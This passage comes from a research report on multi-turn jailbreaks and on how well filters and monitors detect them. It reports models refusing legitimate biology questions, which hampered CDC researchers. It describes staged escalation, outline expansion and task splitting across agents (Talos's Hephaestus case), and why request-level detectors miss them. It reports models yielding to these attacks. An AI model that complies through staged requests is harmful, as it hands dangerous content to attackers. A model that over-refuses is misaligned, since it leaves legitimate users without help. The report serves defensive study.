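GradSafe was designed for single prompts. To apply it to a conversation, Sheta and colleagues scored every run of *W* consecutive user messages as one text and gave the conversation the highest score. With *W* = 1, the detector scores each message alone, as a request-level filter does. At the other extreme, they scored all the user messages together as one text. They left out the assistant's answers in every case.

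The attacks were 537 jailbreak conversations written by people. There were two sets of harmless conversations, one of 183 generated by a language model and one of 2,000 real conversations matched to the attacks in length. The results below use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

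| Attacks and harmless conversations | Model | One message | Three messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written attacks, generated harmless conversations | Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Human-written attacks, real harmless conversations | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Successful automated escalation, real harmless conversations | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
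| Human-written attacks, real harmless conversations | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

When the detector scored three messages at a time, its AUC fell from 0.98 on generated conversations to 0.76 on real ones. The threshold transferred even less well, since a setting that flagged 9 per cent of the generated conversations flagged 91 per cent of the real ones. Two features of the data probably exaggerate the difference. The generated conversations were mostly two turns long, so the comparison changes length as well as realism, and the researchers deliberately left jailbreak attempts in some of the real conversations. Even allowing for both, the old threshold is unusable on real traffic. The detector did best on real traffic when it scored one message at a time, but it still caught only about half of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 10 per cent on harmless conversations.

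The third row is closest to a taxonomy-then-expansion jailbreak. It covers 149 conversations in which an automated attacker succeeded by moving step by step from general questions towards forbidden content. The detector couldn't distinguish these from ordinary conversations when it judged one message at a time. When it judged longer stretches, it scored them lower than ordinary conversations. Ordinary users are sometimes upset or argumentative, while the attacker's messages were neutral and formal. The harmful material appeared in the answers, which the detector didn't read.

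On Llama, the detector did worse when given more messages. The researchers attribute this to dilution, in which harmless messages in the same text pull the gradient away from the unsafe reference. On Qwen, the detector did best with all the messages together, though still not well, so dilution doesn't explain the results for every model. A longer input is of limited use to a detector that was built for single prompts and still isn't given the answers. Llama Guard 3, which was designed to read answers too, also did poorly without them, with an AUC of 0.45 on three messages. On the human-written test in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), guard models that do read the conversation ranged from 0.695 for a small version of Llama Guard 3 to 0.997 for Qwen3Guard.

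### What request-level filters still catch

The gradient study also accidentally tested direct requests. The automated attacker had 200 goals, and 51 of its attempts crashed. For those, the researchers kept only the original goal, stated openly in one message. Adding these 51 to the 149 successful conversations raised the AUC for single messages from 0.50 to 0.59, which implies an AUC of about 0.83 for the 51 alone. This is not a controlled comparison, because the goals in the two groups differed, but the detector recognised plain requests fairly well and staged ones no better than chance.

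Dedicated guard models can do better. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), two text guards blocked plainly harmful prompts more often than ordinary harmless ones, by 87 percentage points for one guard and 80 for the other. With harmless prompts chosen to be difficult, the gaps shrank to 22 and 71 points. *COGNIT-Guard* missed six of 369 violations in its own test. These results apply to requests in readable language, since *TRACE* found guard models vulnerable to prompts that hide their wording in a simple code.

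Direct requests are worth blocking even though a patient attacker can avoid making them. A request-level filter is comparatively cheap to run, acts before the model answers, and stops people who don't know how to divide a task or don't bother to. It also catches careless attempts mid-conversation. A player who has collected three features may lose patience and ask for the last two together, or ask the assistant to combine the clues and name the place. Either message contains enough on its own for the filter to block it. A classifier that reads the question and answer together can catch more, and a monitor with the full history also has the list that "And the second?" refers to.

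## Why the model's own refusals weaken as an outline is filled in

Unlike a request-level filter, the model processes the whole conversation, so missing context can't explain why it keeps answering. In some cases the model has no refusal to weaken, because the rules allow each request by itself. For example, Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the history between steps, so earlier turns can't have weakened the refusals of the agents they tested.

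But models also give answers late in a conversation that they would have refused at the start. There are three main candidate explanations:

- Consistency: the model has already answered part of the request, and its earlier text makes another answer of the same kind more likely than a refusal.
- Document completion: the outline turns the request into an unfinished document, so the model works out what belongs under the next heading and not whether to write it.
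- Single-turn training: the model learned to refuse mainly from examples in which one message states the whole request, and this doesn't carry over to conversations in which no message does.

The single-turn training explanation has the most direct evidence, although that evidence comes from small, old models. The evidence for the consistency explanation is mixed, and the best experiment on document completion used multiple-choice questions. No experiment described below isolates the effect of an outline, so applying their results to taxonomy-then-expansion jailbreaks takes some extrapolation.

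### How far refusals fall

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured the decline in three open models. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one forbidden goal, and a guard model labelled every answer safe or unsafe. Depending on the model and the goal, 85 to 100 per cent of first answers were safe, compared with 38 to 61 per cent of sixth answers and 15 to 44 per cent of fifty-first answers.

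The guard model generally rated the simulated user's messages as safer over the same period. If each answer depended only on the message before it, the answers should have become safer too. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests, partial concessions and unsafe answers stay in the history and make further concessions more likely. They also warn that a message such as "And the second?" can look safe to the guard model but still advance the goal through its context. The study covered only two forbidden goals, one in medicine and one in weapons, and relied on a single guard model's labels.

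Length alone doesn't seem to cause the decline. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), which tested models playing an assigned character, refusals of unsafe requests became more common as extended dialogues went on. A harmless lead-in also has little effect by itself. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which presents a method for steering a model's answers internally, tested harmful requests that followed one harmless exchange on the same topic. The share that triggered its refusal-related signal fell only from 93.0 to 89.5 per cent. One exchange is a very short history, but together the two results suggest that the content of the earlier turns matters more than their number.

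### Staged conversations and repeated requests

Li and colleagues tested this more directly by making the same forbidden requests in three ways. In the direct condition, the attacker just asked. In the repeated condition, the attacker reworded the request after each refusal, within the same conversation and without adding harmless context. In the staged condition, the attacker began with safe, related topics and moved to more sensitive ones before making the request. The repeated and staged conversations were similar in length. The table gives the attack success rates.

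| Model | Direct | Repeated | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

Repetition added between 2 and 6 percentage points to the direct rate, while staging added between 39 and 62. A longer conversation was therefore not enough to produce the effect. All four models date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current products, but the gap between the conditions is large on all four.

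A second experiment varied the order of the preparatory questions and kept the number of turns fixed. The questions became steadily more sensitive, stayed mild, or varied in sensitivity in no particular order. On Llama-3, the rising order succeeded 82 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for mild questions and 48 per cent for the mixed order. Li and colleagues write that the rising order did best on all seven models, but their figures show that it tied with mild questions on the two Vicuna models and with the mixed order on Mistral.

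The ties are weak evidence against staging, because they occur at success rates of 96 to 100 per cent, where there is almost no room for a difference. The comparison with mild questions doesn't isolate the effect of order, because those conversations also lacked the more sensitive material. The mixed order is the better control, and staging's advantage over it depended heavily on the model, ranging from nothing on Mistral to 72 points on both Vicuna models.

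### Could repeated attempts explain the advantage?

A sceptic could argue that multi-turn attacks succeed largely because they give the attacker more attempts, rather than because the conversation history weakens the model's refusals. The attacker needs only one success, so a model that was just as likely to refuse at the tenth message as at the first would still fail more often over a long conversation than on a single request.

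The numbers make this plausible. Suppose every direct request to GPT-4o had an independent 12 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

1 − 0.88<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.72,

which is about what the staged conversations achieved. Llama-3.3-70B would need 11 or 12 attempts at 5 per cent each to reach its staged rate. Real attempts are not independent, though. A direct rate of 12 per cent could mean that the model answers 12 requests in a hundred every time and never answers the other 88, in which case trying again would gain nothing. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and the published rates don't show where.

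The repeated condition in the first experiment isn't a fair test of the sceptic's objection, because the repetitions stayed inside one conversation. Each new attempt followed a record of earlier refusals, which may make further refusals more likely. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), automated attacks succeeded within five turns in 54.7 per cent of conversations on average, but in only 6.64 per cent of those where the model refused the first message. About 29 per cent of conversations began with a refusal, which implies a success rate of roughly 74 per cent for the rest. The paper attributes the difference to the refusal staying in the history. The refused requests may instead have been more plainly forbidden, so that the model would have kept refusing them anyway. If the paper's explanation is right, an attacker who opened a fresh session for each attempt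 would do better than the repeated condition suggests.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that some multi-turn methods lose much of their advantage when researchers cap retries and other search, which supports part of the sceptic's case.

The decline that Salmani and Lewis measured is harder to explain by repeated attempts. They reported the share of safe answers at each point in the conversation, rather than whether any answer so far had been unsafe. If the attempts were independent, that share would stay flat, but it fell by more than half over the long conversations for every model and goal. Some of the fall may be due to better wording, because the simulated user could read the refusals and reword its requests.

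Two experiments would do much to settle the question. One would give a repeating attacker and a staging attacker the same number of messages and the same judge. The repeating attacker would start a fresh session each time and could use what it had learned from earlier refusals. If it did as well as the staging attacker, the conversation history would explain little of the staging attacker's success.

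The other test would take the last request of each successful staged conversation, rewrite it to make sense alone, and send it many times with and without the earlier conversation. In the treasure hunt, "And the second?" would become "What is the terrain around the prize?" If the model usually refused the rewritten request in a new session but answered it in the old conversation, the history would be responsible for the answer. For an outline, the judge would also have to assess the assembled answers.

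If these jailbreaks succeed mostly through repeated attempts, an operator can stop many of them by counting refusals and limiting retries. Those measures would do little against a conversation in which the model never refuses.

### Consistency with earlier answers

A language model continues text, so earlier concessions may lead to more. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, tested a version of this on 17 frontier models acting as agents. Each model received a log of earlier actions, including three unsafe ones, and had to choose the next action. Under a neutral instruction, the strongest safety-trained models chose an unsafe action less than 4 per cent of the time. Adding one sentence that told them to stay consistent with the log raised the rate to between 91 and 98 per cent.

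The same sentence had little effect when every action in the log was safe: unsafe choices stayed below 7 per cent. The sharp rise therefore needed both an unsafe history and a reason to follow it. The flagship was the most affected model in each safety-trained family, so greater capability did not protect against the effect.

A request to fill in the next heading in the same way as the last might supply such a reason. Rodríguez Salgado did not test this, and choosing an action from a list differs from writing a section. Under the neutral instruction, the strongest models almost never followed a bad precedent, which counts against the simplest version of the consistency explanation.

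In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft studied consistency through the model's internal activity. They took five successful escalation conversations and changed what came before the final answer while keeping the answer's text fixed. They then used a small classifier to label the activity at each token (a word or piece of a word) as closer to harmful or harmless content.

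The researchers put the whole earlier conversation into one user message, so that the history no longer identified which words were the model's own. The results were nearly identical, which suggests that the model doesn't give its own words special weight. The researchers also blocked the influence of the model's earlier answers on the final one. In some conversations, the final answer then registered as more harmful, which suggests that the earlier answers had helped to make it look harmless. In others the change was much smaller, and the researchers suspect that the user's messages were mainly responsible for that effect.

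Earlier answers can therefore contribute to the failure, apparently because of their content rather than because the model wrote them. A list that the user pastes in may work as well as one the model wrote, which is another reason to doubt that banning outlines would help.

### Completing the document

A refusal is an ordinary reply to an open question, but it fits less easily into a task that specifies the form of the reply. When two of an outline's five headings are filled in, the obvious next step is to write the third, and declining leaves a visible gap.

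Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *When Choices Become Risks*, a study of multiple-choice questions. They wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese and English, each with four harmful options and no option to decline. They tested 14 models on each question in several formats, from an open question to increasingly explicit instructions to choose. They counted an answer as severe if it contained workable steps or other information that made the harm substantially easier to carry out.

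In Chinese, the average rate of severe answers rose from 4.7 per cent for open questions to 53.4 per cent for the format that produced the most unsafe answers. In English, it rose from 5.0 to 51.7 per cent. The harmful aim was the same in every format. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to at most 1.7 per cent of the Chinese questions in any format, whereas GPT-4o reached 31 per cent.

Chen and colleagues then asked for more elaboration, including concrete procedures, but this only partly restored refusals. In the most demanding format, the severe rate was 31.6 per cent in Chinese and 44.1 per cent in English. Some models recovered much more than the average, such as Qwen3-Max, which gave unsafe answers to 65.7 per cent of the Chinese questions at its peak and 12.7 per cent in the most demanding format. A likely reason is that asking for a procedure makes the harm explicit again. But the recovery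 was considerably weaker on questions that other language models wrote, so operators can't count on a demand for detail to trigger a refusal.

Adding an option to decline, or a safety reminder before the question, substantially reduced unsafe answers from several of the more capable models, often to near zero. These models could evidently recognise the problem, and they declined more readily when the format gave them a way to do so. Chen and colleagues caution that their formats also differed in how forceful and detailed the instructions were, so the experiment doesn't isolate one cause.

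Outlines differ from the multiple-choice questions, which stated their harmful purpose in a single message. The headings of an outline can be entirely harmless, and expanding them spreads requests for detail over many turns, which may give the model less of a signal than a sudden request for a procedure. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in 2024 that asking for further expansion in a conversation raised the attack's average success rate to 65 per cent and the relevance and detail of the unsafe content by 33 per cent, according to SC Media's *New LLM jailbreak method with 65% success rate developed by researchers*.

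### Safety training on single messages

Bullwinkel and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the single-turn training explanation. They compared an ordinary Llama-3-8B with a version that other researchers had hardened using "circuit breakers". This training makes the model's internal activity on harmful content differ from the original model's, which disrupts a harmful answer as the model writes it. The training examples were single requests with their answers.

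The hardened model's developers found that a range of unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded against it 3.8 per cent of the time on average. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated escalation attacks against it, 54.2 per cent succeeded. The two studies used different requests and judges, and the automated attacker could take up to ten turns and back up ten times, so the sceptic's point about repeated attempts applies here too. Comparing models within the second study avoids most of these problems. The same escalation attacks succeeded against the ordinary model 64.2 per cent of the time, so the hardening reduced their success rate by only 10 percentage points.

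As the researchers included more of the earlier conversation, the classifier tended to rate the model's internal activity on the final answer as less harmful. When they replaced the conversation with a direct statement of the forbidden request, it rated the activity on the same answer as much more harmful. The researchers propose that the model complies with each message in an escalation because the message lacks an explicitly harmful context. By the last turn, on their account, the model has everything it needs to write the forbidden answer but still represents that answer as harmless.

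The classifier was more than 99 per cent accurate on single exchanges it had not seen before, but in longer conversations it may have responded to something other than harm that distinguishes them from single exchanges. The analysis also rests on five conversations and two versions of one small model.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026) reached what looks like the opposite result in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*. They studied three small open models under three kinds of multi-turn attack. For each model, they subtracted the average internal state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, and the further a new prompt's state lies along it, the more harmful the prompt appears.

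Attacks became easier to separate from harmless conversations as the conversation went on. They were easiest to separate when the model had the full history, and generally harder when the researchers removed the history or put it all into one message. This suggests that the models had information about the harm but that it did not lead them to refuse. Earlier research on single prompts, which Husieva and Alvarez build on, had shown that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. In the multi-turn attacks, the direction for harm was only weakly aligned with the direction the researchers used as a stand-in for refusal, which separated failed attacks from successful ones.

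Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the model's activity during its answer, using a classifier trained on single exchanges. Husieva and Alvarez measured it at the end of the user's message, and their clearest separation came from directions derived from whole conversations. Both results could hold if the model represents the harm in a long conversation, but in a form that single-turn training never connected to refusal. A detector built from single exchanges would then miss the harm for much the same reason.

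That reading supports the training explanation but doesn't prove it. Husieva and Alvarez describe their results as correlational and note that later messages may simply state the harmful aim more openly, which would make attacks easier to separate regardless of how the model used the information. They propose altering the internal signals during a conversation to see whether the model's behaviour changes. If strengthening the signal for harm brought refusals back, the weak link between recognising harm and refusing would be a cause of the failure. Another test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with refusals in long conversations and one without, and compare how quickly their refusals decline.

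## How often multi-turn attempts succeed on deployed models

The experiments on weakening refusals mostly used small or old models, so they give little idea of how often current commercial models fail. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Scale AI study, found that human attackers succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time against defences that automated single-turn attacks beat less than 10 per cent of the time. In May 2026, the networking and security company Cisco published tests of 15 commercial models. Multi-turn attacks succeeded against all 15, at rates from 8 to 88 per cent.

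### Cisco's tests of 15 closed models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models (those with unpublished parameters) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts, 30,090 in all, and measured the share that succeeded. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's answers.

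Many of the single-turn prompts used a trick such as paraphrase or impersonation, and Cisco's team selected prompts partly for their high success rates. The results therefore describe how the models handle difficult attacks, not how often ordinary users obtain forbidden content.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent for ten of the models. The single-turn rate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026), and those for Nova Micro and Nova Lite were calculated from the gaps that Conley and Chang report.

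| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6 | 16.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |

The other five models, three from Anthropic and two small versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 12.2 and 13.5 per cent. The median across all 15 was 16.2 per cent, which describes the group better than the widely reported maximum of 88 per cent. The study has no rates for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 because it predates both.

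Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks on average. If the attacks were independent, the margin of error would be 2 to 5 percentage points. But attacks within the same conversation may tend to succeed or fail together, which would make the real margins wider. The 5-point difference between the two Claude Opus models could be due to chance. The difference between GPT-5.4 and its small versions, which failed about half as often, is probably too large to be due to chance.

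These rates also count attacks rather than conversations, and each conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average. The share of conversations with at least one success could therefore be much higher. For GPT-5.4, it would be about 74 per cent if the attacks were independent, and about 25 per cent if the successes were concentrated in as few conversations as possible. An operator who wants to know how many users would eventually get forbidden content needs the rate per conversation.

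### Why the Amazon models went the other way

Attacks on all three of Amazon's Nova models succeeded less often over several turns than in one. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate in the study, although about a third of the single-turn prompts worked on it. Cisco presents this as evidence that single-turn scores don't predict how well a model resists multi-turn attacks.

The lower multi-turn success rate on the Nova models reflects which attacks the researchers chose, not any added safety from conversation. An attacker who can send many messages can also send only one, so the best multi-turn attack can't do worse than the best single-turn attack. The researchers sorted the single-turn prompts by trick and the multi-turn attacks by conversational strategy, and the Nova models may have been weak against tricks that the multi-turn attacks seldom used but a real attacker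 would use.

The increases for the other models need similar caution because Cisco's comparison changes the attacks as well as the number of turns, whereas the controlled tests of staging described earlier used the same forbidden requests in every condition. Conley and Chang call their analysis comparative rather than causal.

Extra attempts could also account for much of the increase. Suppose an attacker made *n* independent single-turn attempts and needed only one to succeed. For GPT-5.2, the multi-turn rate would follow from

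1 − (1 − 0.047)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.235,

which gives an *n* of between five and six. The same calculation gives about five for both Claude Opus models and for Grok without reasoning, seven for Gemini 3 Pro, ten for GPT-5.4 and two for Grok with reasoning. Those are plausible numbers of chances for an attacker to have in one conversation. Real attempts aren't independent, so the calculation doesn't show that retries caused the increase, but the published rates can't rule it out.

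Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points, which would apply to eight of the 15. This rule is a poor test of safety because it flags Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate, but would pass a model that failed 60 per cent of both tests. Separate limits on each rate would avoid this problem. Conley and Chang also suggest holding a deployment for review if success rates for the most effective single-turn tricks, or for the types of content where models fail most, rise by more than 3 points between releases. Their proposal that developers publish multi-turn rates by strategy with every release is better supported than the 15-point rule, because a buyer who saw only the single-turn rates would rank the models very differently from one who also saw the multi-turn rates.

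Conley and Chang point out that the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST and Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act both call for testing against attacks, but neither specifies whether the tests must run over several turns. A developer that reports only single-turn results may therefore believe it has complied with both.

### The effect of reasoning on Grok

The comparison between Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning mode is cleaner, because the model and the attacks were the same. In reasoning mode, a model works through a problem before answering. Turning it on cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent and that of single-turn attacks from 34.2 to 24.0 per cent.

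Reasoning may let the model work out where a conversation is heading before it replies. That would explain why the multi-turn rate fell further, but the study didn't test this. It also compared only one model, Grok, with and without reasoning, and Grok's rate with reasoning on was still the third highest of the 15.

The result means a safety test applies only to the configuration tested. Cisco found no public benchmark or model card (a developer's summary of a model's properties and tests) that captured an effect this large. A company that turns off reasoning to save time or money could considerably weaken its safeguards without seeing the change in published scores.

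A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to attack. Multi-turn attacks succeeded about twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on its small versions. Perhaps the larger model gives fuller answers, which a judge is more likely to count as a successful attack, but the study has no measure of answer quality to test this.

### Escalation and information decomposition

Conley and Chang analyse five multi-turn strategies: role-play, ambiguous context, reframing after a refusal, escalation, and information decomposition (Cisco's name for decomposition attacks). The last two most resemble a taxonomy-then-expansion jailbreak.

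Across all the models, escalation succeeded in 20.0 per cent of attempts, the lowest rate of the five strategies. Role-play had the highest rate, 29.9 per cent, and information decomposition fell between them. Two highly vulnerable models, Gemini 3 Pro and the non-reasoning version of Grok, pull such averages up. Excluding them lowers the simple average of the 15 multi-turn rates from 27.5 to 19.3 per cent, so for most of the models, the rates for these strategies are probably lower than the pooled figures.

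Escalation ranked last in Cisco's tests, which compared it with other multi-turn strategies. The earlier controlled tests found a large effect from staging, but they compared staged conversations with direct and repeated requests. The results are consistent because escalation can work much better than asking directly and still do slightly worse than role-play.

Success rates depended far more on the model than on the strategy. Within each strategy, the most and least exposed models differed by 80 to 89 points, while the strategies differed by only about 10 points on average. A defence against one strategy would therefore leave a very exposed model open to the others. Grok without reasoning, for example, had high success rates for all five strategies.

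Success rates also varied widely with the subject of the request. Among subjects with at least 50 attacks, they ranged from 3.7 per cent for bomb threats (2 of 54) to 61.3 per cent for murder (46 of 75), so the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of subjects in the test. Most models faced only five attacks on each subject, which is too few to rank individual models on a subject, because one more success would raise a model's rate by 20 points.

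None of the studies in this section measures taxonomy-then-expansion conversations separately. Under Cisco's categories, such a conversation could count as information decomposition, because the headings divide the subject, or as escalation, because the answers become more detailed. Cisco's rates for those two strategies are the closest it provides, but they include many conversations without an outline and shouldn't be used to estimate the success rate of conversations that have one.

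A direct measurement would require testing the same forbidden goals in at least three conditions: a plain request, an outline followed by questions about its entries, and the same questions without the outline. A judge would assess the collected answers from each conversation. Comparing the last two conditions would show how much the outline contributes, and comparing both with the plain request would show how much the attacker gains by dividing the task.

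### Cisco's biology tests

In July 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on further Cisco tests, this time about biological weapons. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon*, the researchers gradually steered conversations around the restrictions of major chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and obtained potentially dangerous answers within five turns.

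This shows that the safeguards of all three chatbots can fail in a short conversation, but not how often they do. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports success rates of up to 88 per cent alongside the biology result. That matches the highest rate in the May study, which was Grok's rate across many subjects, so it shouldn't be read as a rate for biology.

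OpenAI said in response to the newspaper's reporting that its safety measures had become "significantly stronger", according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*. The company said it trains its models to refuse requests for harmful instructions and evaluates every model before release. It also uses account enforcement and extra checks on sensitive biology questions, Digital Trends reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers say they work closely with the US government before releases and suspend or restrict suspicious accounts, according to Antena 3's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the same investigation. These statements are about the companies' safeguards in general and don't address Cisco's conversations.

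Stricter refusals would hinder some legitimate work. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers. Anthropic's restrictions reportedly hampered researchers at the CDC, the US public-health agency, who needed information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. A developer could lower the success rate in tests like Cisco's by refusing more biology questions, but that rate alone wouldn't show the effect on these users.

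### Task splitting in real misuse

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, provides some evidence of what attackers actually do, beyond what researchers' tests show is possible. Talos collected logs of prompts that malicious users had left on machines running AI coding tools. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini among those tools.

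Talos found that some users effectively bypassed the safeguards by splitting risky work across several sessions and files. The clearest case was Hephaestus, a set of attack tools that divided a campaign among more than a dozen AI agents. Each agent had a narrow role and none had the full objective, so no single task resembled a complete attack. Talos reports that the operators compromised several targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, and that it found little or no sign that the models had refused.

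Hephaestus resembles session splitting more than the expansion of an outline in one conversation. Talos describes the division of work as the main method of evasion, but the operators also had an ordinary engineering reason for it, since agents complete narrow tasks more reliably. They could have chosen the same design without intending to evade safeguards. The detection problem would be the same either way, because a safeguard would receive only harmless-looking pieces.

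In another case, a user with little technical skill asked a model for software that could flood websites with traffic, and described the work as a test of his own equipment. The model later objected repeatedly, but it had already supplied the basic functions. In the treasure hunt, refusing only the fifth feature would also come too late, because just four places would be left to dig.

Splitting was often unnecessary. Talos saw many users succeed with an unverified claim of permission or ownership. One user met resistance from a commercial model and switched to an uncensored one, which completed the work, so better safeguards on closed models would not have stopped that user.

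The logs can't provide a success rate because they come only from people who left traces that Talos could recover. People who gave up after a refusal may have left few or none, so the collection could make safeguards look weaker than they are. It does include cases in which models refused to test a company's systems without proof of authorisation. The logs are good evidence that task splitting occurs in real misuse and sometimes works, but not that it is common or usually works.

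### How errors by the judge distort the rates

A reported success rate also depends on the judge that decides which attempts succeeded. Suppose 1,000 players try to make the treasure-hunt assistant reveal the prize's location, and 20 succeed. An automated judge correctly counts 95 per cent of the successes but also counts 5 per cent of the failures as successes. It would report 19 real successes and 49 false ones, a rate of 6.8 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent. If 880 players had succeeded, the same judge would report 84.2 per cent, much closer to the true rate of 88 per cent.

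Judging errors matter most for low rates, such as the single-turn results for Claude and GPT models. Conley and Chang describe GPT-5.4's increase from 2.7 to 24.7 per cent as ninefold. If judging errors had added two points to both rates, the true increase would be about thirtyfold. The difference would still be 22 points, so it is a safer figure to quote than the ratio.

Conley and Chang used the success labels already in their dataset without rechecking them. They warn readers to treat the rates as results under that labelling method, not as an absolute measure of harm. A judge that examines every answer has more chances to wrongly flag a success in a longer conversation, which alone could make multi-turn rates look higher than single-turn rates.

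A judge that examines each answer separately can also miss a taxonomy-then-expansion jailbreak. In the treasure-hunt example, a judge with the same threshold as the filter would record five failures even though the player goes to the right place. Published success rates for these conversations could therefore be too low.

### Success without harm

Correctly judging that a model gave forbidden content doesn't show that the content was accurate or useful. A scientist told *The New York Times* that one long chatbot answer about making a virus was not fully accurate, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. But Digital Trends reports that experts who reviewed some real ChatGPT conversations about poisons and biological weapons judged part of the information dangerously accurate. Checking accuracy takes specialists and sometimes laboratory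 work, which is hard to do for thousands of test conversations.

A success rate doesn't measure how much an answer helps the user. Accurate content can add little if the user could easily have found it elsewhere or lacks the skill to use it, and an inaccurate answer can help someone who knows enough to correct it. The rate also gives every success the same weight, although the topics Cisco tested ranged from murder to branded content. Two models with the same rate could pose very different risks if one fails mostly on minor matters and the other on weapons.

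### The vendor's interest and the missing safeguards

Cisco has a commercial interest in concluding that models need outside protection. In its account of the May study, it argues that security has to move outside the model and says the findings are meant to inform products such as Cisco AI Defense. It has the same interest in the biology tests and the Talos logs, so the three sources don't independently confirm one another.

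A company's commercial interest can influence which attacks it selects and which numbers it puts first, but this is no reason to dismiss the figures. Conley and Chang published the Amazon results, which complicate the claim that more turns make attacks more successful, and they list many of the limits described here. The results would be more convincing if a group that sells no safeguards repeated the tests and opened the transcripts to other researchers under suitable controls.

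The May study also tested the models without the system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to the model), content filters or custom software that a finished product may include. Additional safeguards could make attacks on a product succeed much less often. Amy Chang, one of the study's authors, said in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, "Guardrails attenuate risk but do not eliminate it." But a product can be easier to attack than the bare model if its instructions weaken refusals, as the instruction to stay consistent did in Rodríguez Salgado's tests.

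An added safeguard lowers the success rate only by stopping attacks that the model itself fails to stop. If one stopped nine out of ten of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.4, the rate would fall from 24.7 to about 2.5 per cent. A request-level filter is unlikely to do that well against taxonomy-then-expansion jailbreaks, for the reasons given earlier.

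## Monitors that read the whole conversation

A conversation monitor reads the outline and the entries completed so far, so it can detect jailbreaks that a request-level filter cannot. In tests, such monitors distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones well, but many flag a conversation before anything harmful has happened. Because misuse is probably rare, nearly all the conversations they flag in ordinary traffic would be harmless.

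### The basic procedure

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by three choices: which part of the conversation it reads, after which messages it gives a score, and how it computes the score. At each scoring point, the monitor follows four steps:

1. Take the history, including the newest message.
2. Give the evidence so far a score, *σ<sub>t</sub>*.
3. Compare the score with a threshold, *θ*, that the operator has set.
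4. Allow the conversation to continue, send it to a reviewer or block it.

The monitor flags the conversation at the first message *t* where *σ<sub>t</sub>* ≥ *θ*. An operator can also set two thresholds, a lower one for review and a higher one for blocking.

Suppose the treasure-hunt organisers use a monitor whose score is the number of bits the player would have after the next answer. It sends the conversation for review at 4 bits and blocks it at 6.

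| Player's message | What the answer would reveal | Total bits | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kinds of clue describe a hiding place? | Nothing about the prize | 0 | Allow |
| What is the first one for the prize? | Quarter of the island | 2 | Allow |
| And the second? | Terrain | 4 | Review |
| The third? | Nearest landmark | 6 | Block |

This adds a review step to the earlier check on the running total. Withholding the third answer leaves 64 places, as before. Nobody can count bits in real dialogue, so a language model or a trained classifier has to estimate the score.

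Nobody can count bits in real dialogue, so a language model or a trained classifier has to estimate the score.

### Rereading the user's messages

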